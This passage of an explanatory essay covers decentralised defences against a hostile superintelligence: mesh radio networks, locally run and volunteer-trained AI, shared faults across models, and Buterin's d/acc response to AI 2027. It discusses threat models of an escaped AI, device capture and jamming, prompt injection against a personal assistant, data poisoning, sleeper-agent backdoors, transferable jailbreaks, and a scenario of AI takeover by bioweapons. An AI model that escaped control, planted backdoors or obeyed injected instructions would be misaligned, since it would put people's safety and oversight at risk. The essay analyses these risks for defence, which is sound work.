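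How much this matters depends on how capable the AI is. An escaped AI only slightly cleverer than people might badly need money that nobody could freeze, because it would have to buy almost everything it used. A superintelligence could probably get money in other ways, including from people who didn't know whom they were paying. Checks on who rents large amounts of computing power would hinder both, wherever their money came from, and don't require anyone to be able to shut down the ledger.

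## Radio networks without an operator

Ethereum has no owner, but its validators reach one another over the internet, which governments and telephone companies can switch off. *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* (Schmidheiser and Radenkovic, 2026) cites a count of 271 government-ordered shutdowns in 2025. In a mesh network, users' own devices relay messages, so there is no central operator to capture or cut off. Such a network might also let repair crews talk during a blackout. Its designers had hikers, protesters and storms in mind, so we can only infer how it would fare against a superintelligence.

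### One message through a Meshtastic network

Meshtastic is free software for small radio boards. One of these boards cost about $18 in 2025, according to *Dual-Radio BLE-LoRa Hierarchical Mesh for Infrastructure-Free Emergency Communication* (2026). Suppose that during a power cut Ana wants to tell Ben, who lives behind a hill, that the clinic has water. She types the message on her phone, which sends it by Bluetooth to a board on her windowsill.

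The board encrypts the text with a key that only Ana's and Ben's boards can compute. For a group message, it would use a key that the whole group shares. Meshtastic's *Overview* gives the default group's key, so anyone can read what people send there. The board then adds a 16-byte header with the sender's number, the recipient's number, a message number and the count of relays still allowed, which starts at three. The header stays unencrypted because relays have to read it.

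When the channel is quiet, the board transmits by LoRa (short for "long range"), a low-power radio method that encodes data as tones sweeping up or down in frequency. The receiver is set to match the shape of the sweep, so it can pick out a signal fainter than the background noise. The legal limit on transmission power is half a watt in Europe's most popular band for Meshtastic and one watt in North America.

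A board that hears the message discards it if it has seen the message number before. Otherwise it waits a moment before relaying. Meshtastic's *Mesh Broadcast Algorithm* explains that boards receiving a faint signal tend to wait least, because they are probably farthest from the sender and can carry the message further. A board that hears a neighbour relay the message first normally drops its own copy. The developers call this managed flooding.

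In Ana's case, a board on the hilltop relays the message and lowers the count to two. Ben's board decrypts the text, passes it to his phone and sends back an acknowledgement. If none arrives, Ana's board resends the message, up to five tries in all. After a successful exchange, Ana's board records the hilltop relay and addresses later messages for Ben to that relay alone.

Make:'s *Meshtastic Walkie-Textie* gives the usual range between two handheld boards as 3 to 5 miles (5 to 8 km). The range falls to under a mile among the tall buildings of downtown San Francisco and can reach 50 miles from a clear hilltop. The ground-to-ground record is 206 miles (331 km).

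### Reticulum, Bitchat and Briar

Reticulum, designed by the engineer Mark Qvist, instead finds routes from announcements that each device occasionally sends. Every relay that passes on an announcement records which neighbour it came from, and later messages to the device follow that route in reverse. A message that goes through three relays takes four transmissions, even if fifty other boards are within radio range. The announcements also use airtime, so Reticulum limits their share of each link's capacity, and a route becomes outdated when a relay moves.

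Routing of this general kind can carry much more traffic than flooding. *A Position- and Energy-Aware Routing Strategy for Subterranean LoRa Mesh Networks* (2025) simulated 17 LoRa devices and found that its own routing method handled 185 per cent more traffic before delays built up, but those devices did not move. TheBentern and GUVWAF, two of Meshtastic's lead developers, concede in *Why Meshtastic uses managed flood routing* that flooding is inefficient. However, flooding copes well with people who walk around and needs little memory.

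Bitchat and Briar run on phones, so they need no extra hardware. Bitchat, which Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey released in July 2025, floods messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth. According to Громова's *Скачайте три этих мессенджера*, a message can make up to seven hops of about 100 metres, and other phones hold it for 12 hours if the recipient is away. Seven hops would cover about 700 metres at best. Phones often shut down background apps to save power, which drops them from the network.

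Briar keeps a private message on the sender's phone until the recipient's phone comes within Bluetooth range, joins the same Wi-Fi network or connects through Tor, an anonymity network on the internet. The message doesn't pass through strangers' phones, so without the internet it can't arrive until the sender and recipient are near each other. Group posts spread from member to member in the same way.

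| System | Usual link | Distance per link | Speed over the air | Price and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meshtastic | LoRa | 5–8 km, much less in cities | 0.3–22 kilobits a second | Board from about $18; roughly 10 milliamps when listening |
| Reticulum | LoRa, Wi-Fi, cable and others | Depends on the link | Depends on the link | Similar boards for LoRa |
| Bitchat | Bluetooth | 30–100 m | Up to about 1,000 kilobits a second | Free; drains the phone |
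| Briar | Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or Tor | Tens of metres by Bluetooth | Depends on the link | Free; drains the phone |

A board that draws 10 milliamps would run for 12 days on a 3,000-milliamp-hour battery, which is smaller than the battery in most phones. Boards with less efficient chips draw several times as much current. A small solar panel can power an efficient board indefinitely, and volunteers power relays on hilltops this way.

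### How much a mesh can carry

At Meshtastic's default setting, called Long Fast, a board sends about 1 kilobit per second. The longest text is about 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits, so sending it takes

1,600 ÷ 1,000 = 1.6 seconds.

Boards within radio range of each other share one channel, and two that transmit at once usually disrupt each other's signals. If ten relays within range of one another all repeat a message, they use 16 seconds of the channel. The channel can then carry at most 225 messages an hour, or three for each of 75 people, with no idle time. If managed flooding limits the repeats of Ana's message to two, the three transmissions take 4.8 seconds, and the channel can carry 750 messages an hour.

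Real networks fail well before the channel is full. In *Is LongFast Holding Your Mesh Back?* (TheBentern), volunteers in Wellington, New Zealand, say their mesh became unusable in 2024 after it passed 150 boards. At busy sites the channel was in use over 65 per cent of the time at peaks. Most of the traffic was automatic reports of the boards' names, positions and battery levels. Meshtastic's software now sends position and battery reports less often once a mesh exceeds 40 boards. With 62 boards on Long Fast, for example, an hourly report is sent every 168 minutes instead.

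The Wellington group solved its problem by switching every board to a setting about ten times faster, at which a full-length text takes 0.15 seconds. Faster settings reduce range. Meshtastic's *Radio Settings* puts the loss from this switch at 10 decibels, which cuts the distance in open air to about a third. A laboratory test, *Resilience Analysis in Off-Grid LoRa Mesh Networks* (2026), reports a far larger gap of 60 to 70 decibels between the slowest and fastest groups of settings. But its slow boards kept working at signal losses well beyond the limit Meshtastic calculates for them, so some signal may have leaked past the test equipment. Wellington's longest permanent link, 254 km between two high sites, still worked after the switch.

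Even the faster setting suits only short texts. A 3-megabyte photograph (24 million bits) would occupy the channel for nearly seven hours on Long Fast and 37 minutes on Wellington's setting, not counting the time relays would take to repeat it.

Adding boards doesn't solve this, because each new board adds its owner's messages as well as relaying other people's. If a mesh grows to cover 100 times the area with 100 times the people, a message between two people chosen at random has to travel about ten times as far. It then needs about ten times as many relays, so each person can send only about a tenth as much. Piyush Gupta and P. R. Kumar proved a more exact version of this result in 2000. The internet avoids the limit by carrying long-distance traffic over cables, which don't use the shared radio spectrum. A mesh can therefore serve a neighbourhood whose residents mostly message each other,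 and it could send a few urgent texts further, but it couldn't replace the internet for a country.

### Downloads and delivered messages

Most of the evidence from recent shutdowns is download counts. Iran cut off the internet from 8 to 18 January 2026. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) reports that people downloaded Noghteha, a Persian version of Bitchat, more than 72,000 times in the first three days. Around Uganda's election that month, people downloaded Bitchat more than 28,000 times, according to Telegraph India's *Jack Dorsey's messaging app Bitchat surges*. Researchers usually study shutdowns by measuring internet traffic, which doesn't include messages sent directly between phones, so these measurements can't show how many of those messages arrived.

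Counts of active users are slightly better evidence. During student protests in Delhi in July 2026, Bitchat passed 250,000 active users in a day, a record for the app, and its downloads in India rose more than eightfold in a week, according to CNA's *Preparing for disruption*. Nigam Mishra, a 22-year-old who promoted the app among the protesters, told CNA that it worked well over short distances and could help friends who had got separated, but he didn't think it performed as well as WhatsApp. Protesters in Nepal had also used Bitchat in 2025.

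The tests that have counted deliveries were small. *FoSAM* (2026) tried a different phone-to-phone system on four devices in a crowded cafeteria, where 31 of 48 messages arrived in time for the recipient to decrypt them. Most of the failures involved one phone too far from the others. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic simulated protests with 100 phones. Earlier simulations like theirs had found that flooding made the phones' signals collide, so they tested a system in which groups of phones choose leaders to pass messages on. When the phones were set to avoid congested neighbours, about 8 per cent more messages reached at least one recipient during a simulated march. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic also describe Anix, a system that may need nearly a day to get a message to 90 per cent of its users.

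One of the clearest accounts of messages getting through in a disaster involves ordinary voice radio, not a mesh. After Hurricane Helene hit North Carolina in 2024, a landslide cut off Justin Hamel's neighbourhood, and he handed out walkie-talkies, which neighbours used to share news of water and supplies. Once, he relayed a medical emergency to 911, which sent a helicopter, according to BPR's *How grassroots radio networks are helping WNC prepare for future communications outages* (2026). Volunteers around Buffalo, New York, have since built a LoRa text network with 90 relays for winter storms. Their founder told WKBW, in *No internet?*, that it was no replacement for 911.

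### Jamming and locating a transmitter

Jamming drowns out a signal with a stronger one on the same frequency, which blocks messages without letting the attacker read or alter them. Radio signals weaken with at least the square of the distance, so jamming a whole country would take many transmitters or very powerful ones. When Iran jammed the satellite network Starlink in January 2026, some areas lost up to 80 per cent of their data at times, while others were barely affected. A Ugandan government team claimed to have blocked Bitchat's Bluetooth signals that month, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

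Transmitting also reveals a board's position. Two receivers with directional aerials can each measure the signal's direction, and the board is where the two lines cross. The unencrypted header then identifies the board. Briar and Bitchat users are harder to find from afar because Bluetooth has a short range, but a searcher in the same crowd could pick up their signals.

Even a capable AI would need equipment within radio range to do either of these, but it might be able to use devices already there. Phones and laptops contain Bluetooth radios, so an AI that had captured thousands of them in a city could interfere with Bitchat from another continent. Few household devices contain a LoRa radio, so Meshtastic, and Reticulum when it runs over LoRa, are harder to attack remotely. The AI would need a robot, a hired helper or a captured LoRa device within range.

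Some owners give up this advantage by connecting their boards to the internet. This can join distant meshes, but it also copies local traffic, including headers and sometimes positions, to servers that a remote attacker could read. Each message carries a mark showing whether its sender allows this copying, but a hostile board could ignore it.

### False devices and shared software

No authority vouches for anyone's identity on a mesh. A Meshtastic board therefore accepts the first key it receives for a given node number, and an attacker whose key arrives before the real owner's could pose as that owner. Most boards keep only 120 others in memory, so an attacker could also invent enough fake boards to push out the real ones. Meshtastic accepted this risk so that it could work without a central authority, and has since reduced it. Most boards now keep old keys in a separate store and sign any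 broadcast with room for a signature. By default, they still accept many unsigned messages so that older boards keep working.

Ana and Ben can largely avoid the problem by comparing keys in person. Group messages are harder to protect, because on an ordinary channel anyone with the shared key can send an unsigned message in another member's name. An AI could steal that key from one member's phone over the internet, but it would still need a radio within range, or a board connected to the internet, to send the false message.

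Shared software exposes every board to the same mistake. In 2025, Meshtastic's developers disclosed that several manufacturers had installed the software in a way that gave different boards identical keys. NVD's *CVE-2025-52464 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, adds that some boards had generated keys with too little randomness, making them easier to guess. Anyone who had compiled a list of the affected keys could decrypt private messages sent with them. CERT CVE's *CVE-2025-52464* reports that the flaw affected versions from 2.5.0 until the developers fixed it in 2.6.11, which creates the key only when the owner first sets the board's region and warns owners of keys known to be compromised.

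An AI could find a flaw like this from anywhere by studying the published software and a few boards. To read Ana's messages, it would still need a receiver near her or a copy from an internet-connected board. Meshtastic also lacks forward secrecy, a method of changing keys so that a key stolen today can't unlock messages recorded earlier.

Software distribution is easier to attack from a distance. In July 2026, India's government ordered the code-hosting site GitHub to remove Bitchat within three hours, though CNA could still download it about 15 hours later. On 3 October, Apple removed the app from its Indian store at the government's demand, according to Outlook India's *BitChat Removed From India App Store*. Copies already on phones stayed there. An AI that captured a download site could do more harm by replacing the app with a corrupted version, which every new user would install. Reproducible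 builds would help careful users notice the change, but Noghteha's users couldn't check theirs because its source code is secret.

Remote administration is another risk. When Wellington switched settings, the volunteers changed all their main relays by radio on the same day. Anyone who stole their administration keys could use any radio that reached the mesh to shut those relays down just as quickly. A group could turn off remote administration for its most important relays, but somebody would then have to climb the hill to change a setting.

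## AI run and trained outside the large companies

A town that has lost the internet can still receive a warning over a mesh network, but its residents need another way to check whether the warning is true. One proposal is to give each person or town an AI that runs on their own equipment, takes orders only from them, and checks information from stronger AI systems. Buterin wants individuals to have "locally-running AI that is explicitly loyal to them". Daniel Kokotajlo objects to this line in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, pointing out that in one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

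Running an AI locally protects against one kind of capture, though it doesn't make the AI loyal. A company can change or withdraw an AI on its own servers at any time, so an attacker who took over the company would control every customer's AI at once. To change a model running on a computer in a town hall, the attacker would have to get into that computer.

### A local AI that checks messages

Buterin runs such a system himself, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. His AI can read his Signal messages and email, but it can't send messages without his approval. This is a threshold scheme with two holders, the person and the AI. If a stranger's message tricks the AI into following the stranger's instructions, the AI still needs Buterin's approval to send out a private file. Other software limits which files and networks the AI can reach. The trick could still succeed if a misleading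 summary from the AI led him to approve the message.

Taiwan has had an unusually strong reason to build simpler checkers. LY Corporation's *How Accurate Is This Information?* (2025) reports that the V-Dem Institute in Sweden has ranked Taiwan as the country worst affected by false information from abroad for 11 years running. LY's LINE Fact Checker lets people submit a doubtful claim or look up earlier verdicts. Message Checker, which the Taiwanese company Gogolook launched in October 2023, is closer to Buterin's idea. *Gogolook launches a new anti-fraud app* (Yang, 2023) describes it as a free app that uses AI against fraudulent text messages and a decentralised design to protect users' privacy.

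Even this narrow job is hard to do well. Suppose that somebody receives 1,000 messages a month, of which 10 are fraudulent, and that a checker catches 95 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest messages. It will flag

0.95 × 10 + 0.02 × 990 ≈ 9.5 + 19.8

messages, so about two warnings in three will be false, and the user may soon start to ignore them. A superintelligence could make the first term much smaller. If anyone can download the checker, an attacker can try out messages on its own copy until one gets through.

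A local AI is more dependable where checking is much easier than deceiving. It can test whether a message carries a valid signature, whether the sums add up, and whether a quoted document contains the quoted words. It could also reduce a long message to its checkable claims, which might make its length less persuasive. The local model can do all this without being as intelligent as the sender, but it may well need to be as intelligent to judge whether an unfamiliar plan is wise.

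### What people can run on their own hardware

A town that wants its own AI will normally start with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The largest are too big for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. If each parameter takes 4 bits, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. A town or a hospital could buy that much equipment, but few households could. A model with 31 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on one of these cards.

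The large open-weight models are now useful for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and other multi-step tasks for which people pay to use closed models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

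The research group Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with an index that combines many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, five months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has separately compared how well open and closed models can break into computer systems.

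| Published | Measured by | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The rows measure different abilities, so they don't show that the lag is growing. On cyber tasks, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months by which earlier open-weight models trailed. But all the figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concluded that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show. If that applied to Epoch's four months, the true lag would be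 nearly eight. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

Households are further behind than towns. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI within a year. A year could be far too long if AI were improving quickly, because the gap in ability would be much wider. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their models. If a superintelligence or its owner prevented others from catching up, nobody would stay within four months of it.

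### How scattered sites train one model

People who don't want to rely on published models could train their own by pooling their computers. In ordinary training, many chips each process some text and calculate how to adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts the text slightly better. They then average their adjustments, update the model and start the next step. The chips have to exchange data at every step, which is practical inside a data centre but far too slow over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way, at a typical home upload speed, would take 5,000 years.

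DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets the sites work separately for most of the time:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for, say, 500 steps.
3. Each site subtracts the old parameters from the new ones to find its total change.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
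5. Every site uses the average to update the shared model, and the cycle begins again.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and three sites finish their 500 steps with 1.06, 1.02 and 1.10. Their changes are 0.06, 0.02 and 0.10, which average 0.06, so in the simplest version all three continue from 1.06. A run of 100,000 steps needs 200 exchanges instead of 100,000, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

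The separate copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. The loss is small with few sites, but Epoch reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of a single data centre.

Sites can also send less in each exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so the saving compared with sending every change at 32 bits was

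(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

Each site recorded what it had left out and carried most of it over to the next round. With 20 sites, the chips computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged changes for 70 seconds, so they were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time.

DiLoCo still requires every site to hold the whole model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) instead split a model into seven stages, with several machines working on each. Each batch of text passed through one machine at every stage, and the corrections passed back in the opposite direction. Each machine needed only enough memory for its own stage, so people could contribute ordinary graphics cards. There were 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days, yet the system ran at 63 per cent of the efficiency of a data centre.

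### The largest runs and the frontier

The number of arithmetic operations is a better measure of a training run than the number of parameters, because a huge model that has barely started training is useless. The number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The table applies this rule to four distributed runs and compares them with Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, a leading closed model from July 2025.

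| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as many | Approved groups only |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 times as many | At least 70, about 17 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times as many | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards |
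| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 times as many | 48 chips in five US data centres |

Orion has the most parameters and by far the least training. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls the training run a demonstration that the system works, and his company stopped it after about two days to save money. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. In March 2026 it began retraining the model in public and promised to release the result, which should make the claim easier to judge.

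Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the four. It scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, so a town that wanted a capable adviser would get a much better one by downloading a recent open-weight model.

Epoch found that the computing power of distributed training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest AI companies. If both trends continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that volunteers can assemble enough hardware this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the estimate for training Grok 4. A network with hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's mining equipment, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ operations, but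 Bitcoin miners, unlike volunteers, are paid.

### Who could still stop or corrupt a distributed run

Spreading computation over many sites doesn't necessarily spread control. Covenant's participants exchanged their changes to the model through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and a validator chose whose changes to include. Each participant also needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Cruz, whose company is promoting a rival system, puts the cost at about $50 an hour and says "almost no one can join".

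The organisation behind a training run can matter as much as the hardware. Covenant AI announced its model on 10 March 2026, and by late April the company had left Bittensor, the blockchain network it had used for the training. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a governance crisis, after which the remaining participants planned a far larger model without the people who had built the first one. If they succeed, that will be good evidence that such a network can survive losing its founders.

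Pluralis let almost anyone with a suitable graphics card take part, but a single program, the Authorizer, decided which machines could join and which stage each would work on. An attacker that took control of it could shut out honest participants and admit its own machines. Avraham and colleagues say that no participant holds the complete model, which protects the contributors' investment. However, Pluralis also hosts the service that saves copies during training, so the company may be able to assemble all seven stages. A model that nobody holds in full would be a poor choice for a town preparing to be cut off, because it would stop working when the network did.

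Dishonest participants are another danger. Covenant's validator tested a sample of the submitted changes to see whether they improved the model's predictions, and it limited the influence of unusually large ones. This should catch people who submit useless changes to collect the reward. But the test measures performance on ordinary text, so it could easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, which is presumably the kind a superintelligence would plant.

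A run can also be open without being dispersed. In September 2026 Open Athena announced the largest run yet by Marin, an open laboratory whose code and training logs anyone can follow (*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for any one token, and the same rule of thumb puts the run at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. Open Athena expected the main training to finish on 1 December. The run began with a gift of computing power from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Outsiders can look for faults in such a model far more easily than in a closed one, but few of them could afford to train one like it.

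### Faults that separately run models share

If a thousand towns download the same model, every copy has the same faults. Choosing different models should help, but perhaps less than expected. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, far more often than by chance. A town that ran two models and trusted them only when they agreed would accept the wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

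One likely cause of faults shared by different developers' models is that the developers train on much of the same text. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden fault that made it produce gibberish when its input contained a certain phrase. The same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, though the larger ones had trained on about 20 times as much text. The researchers chose a harmless fault, and more dangerous behaviour may be harder to plant. But if several developers collected the same planted pages, their models could all acquire the fault even if the companies had no contact.

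Developers also train new models on the output of older ones, which can pass on traits that are not visible in the text. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues tested this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that broke a strict format and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before the training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards, although the lists contained only numbers. In another test, a model that gave harmful advice passed on the tendency in the same way.

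The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so a town can reduce the risk by choosing models with different ancestry. Towns that each adapt the same downloaded model cannot assume the results are independent. Adapting a model may also fail to remove behaviour its developer put there. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

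An attacker can exploit such similarities by using a model it has to develop attacks on one it doesn't. Andy Zou and colleagues did this in 2023, using open-weight models to find inputs that made closed models ignore their safety rules. At best, their attacks succeeded 88 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 and 54 per cent against GPT-4, but only 2 per cent against Claude 2. One of the open-weight models had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why attacks developed on it worked so well against OpenAI's models.

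All these experiments used current AI, but it seems safe to infer that a superintelligence could exploit shared faults more thoroughly, because it could examine every published model at leisure. A town can compare hashes to confirm that its file matches everyone else's, and a copy downloaded before the superintelligence existed can't contain anything it added. But a matching hash doesn't help if every copy has the same fault. The best precaution is probably to keep several old models from unrelated developers, although the strongest open-weight models come mostly from a few Chinese companies.

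### The dispute over releasing weights

People who favour open weights argue that defenders need powerful AI that nobody can take away from them. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Cisco has released open-weight models that look for flaws in software. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can modify such models for their own needs and collaborate more easily.

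But the same users can remove the safeguards. A company that runs a closed model can refuse a request, suspend a customer or correct a mistake for everyone at once, but it can't do this with a model people have already downloaded. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lag between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted by The Next Web, thinks Delangue's argument is overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

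Papadatos is right about the hospital, and the Firefox result supports him. A fix protects nobody until people install it, but an attacker can study it as soon as it is public. However, keeping new models closed doesn't remove the danger, because criminals can already use the open ones. The lag may be most useful as a head start for defenders. If developers of closed models used them to find flaws in widely used software and got the fixes installed within four to seven months, attackers using an open-weight model of the same ability would have much less to exploit. Delaying the release of the most dangerous models would also give defenders time.

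A superintelligent attacker would gain little from models weaker than itself, so open weights would mainly help the defenders, by leaving them with AI that a captured company could not switch off. The remaining danger is that people might use published models to build a superintelligence without supervision.

### Training that regulators can't easily find

Distributed training makes that danger harder to control. As Epoch points out, many plans for regulating AI assume that the largest models need large data centres, which governments can find. Guard processors would also miss training done on consumer hardware if that hardware were exempt, as Buterin suggests. Most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B had consumer cards.

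So far, distributed training runs have been too small for this to matter much. Covenant-72B used less than a two-hundredth of the computation allowed under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, like the one the guard processors might enforce. If distributed runs continued to grow 20-fold a year, they would reach that cap around the end of 2027, but the trend began with tiny projects and may well slow before then.

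Regulators could act against the central parts of these systems. Covenant depended on Cloudflare's storage and Pluralis on its own Authorizer, and a court could order Cloudflare or Pluralis to stop. Removing those parts would make a training run harder for a superintelligence to capture, but also harder for a government to stop if the run were about to produce a superintelligence. Towns can already download models far better than any that volunteers have trained, so it seems reasonable to keep the central parts for very large runs and concentrate on making the finished models work without them.

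## The dispute over whether scattered defences would hold

A town with its own electricity, radio network and AI model could still lose everything to an AI that commanded an army or released a disease. Vitalik Buterin thinks that enough defences of different kinds, controlled by enough people, could make a takeover too risky to attempt. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the leading AI would probably make sure the defences never worked. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* contains Buterin's July 2025 essay on the subject and comments from Kokotajlo and several other researchers.

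### Buterin's programme and the scenario he answered

Buterin's programme, d/acc, rests on the idea that people can choose which technologies to develop first. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) argues that some technologies can reduce the harm that others do, but that companies pursuing profit won't develop them automatically. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) expands the name to "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) describes four kinds of defence: large physical defences such as fortifications, protection against disease such as better vaccines, protection for computers, and protection for information.

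He was answering a scenario published in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an American company, OpenBrain, racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent, to build superhuman AI. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down to make sure that people can understand its AI's reasoning. In the other, it keeps racing and wrongly believes that its AI is safe. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up running much of the world and comes to see people as an obstacle. In 2030 it infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them, killing most people within hours, and sends drones after the survivors.

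Buterin accepts the scenario's timetable for the sake of argument, though he expects events to move more slowly. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though cures for cancer and ageing arrive by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

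### Disease, hacking and persuasion

Buterin thinks a biological attack, hacking and persuasion would each be less decisive than the scenario assumes. He would counter disease with passive defences, which work without anyone having to notice an attack. Filters and ultraviolet lamps would clean the air in buildings. Some sensors would warn people within hours that they were infected, and others would search the surroundings for unknown viruses. An ordinary PCR test can't detect unknown viruses because it looks for known genetic sequences. If such sensors were common, a biological weapon could not easily spread around the world unnoticed.

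He expects hacking to favour defenders eventually, because developers will use AI to find the flaws in a program before they release it, or to prove that it has none. His evidence includes a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but an AI research tool compiled the figures, so they deserve little weight. He also argues from the scenario's own assumptions that if 100 million superintelligent copies, thinking 2,400 times as fast as people, couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, then superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario supposes. That seems right, but in the scenario those copies work for the attacker, so the defenders would need a capable AI of their own, or code that somebody had secured earlier.

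Buterin wants to counter persuasion with a less uniform internet, so that no single campaign reaches everyone, and a personal AI to help each user assess what they read. He admits that universal adoption would take too long on the scenario's timetable. But he points out that a fairly small number of politicians, officials and programmers make the crucial decisions in the scenario, and they could get such help first. However, a persuader could concentrate on the same few people.

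Buterin says these defences would work only under three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. And it must not control public opinion so completely that nobody wants to prepare. If the conditions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be about 34 per cent. They probably aren't independent, because an AI that controlled public opinion could persuade governments to put it in charge of their police.

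### A disease with a reproduction number of 18

A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people that each infected person infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. The usual estimate for measles, one of the most infectious diseases known, is 12 to 18. Buterin suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt warnings and quarantine by 3, and a simple boost to the immune defences of the airways by 1.5. Together these give

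4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18,

which would bring a disease with a reproduction number of 18 down to 1. Each case would then lead to one more, so the outbreak would neither grow nor shrink. To end it, the measures would have to do slightly better.

These factors are Buterin's rough estimates. He introduces them with "perhaps" and cites no trial, though he thinks the technology could eventually do much better. The figure for clean air depends on how a disease spreads. Filters remove germs from the air, and far-UVC lamps, whose light barely penetrates the skin, can kill germs while people are in the room. Neither helps much when someone coughs in another person's face, or when a disease spreads by touch.

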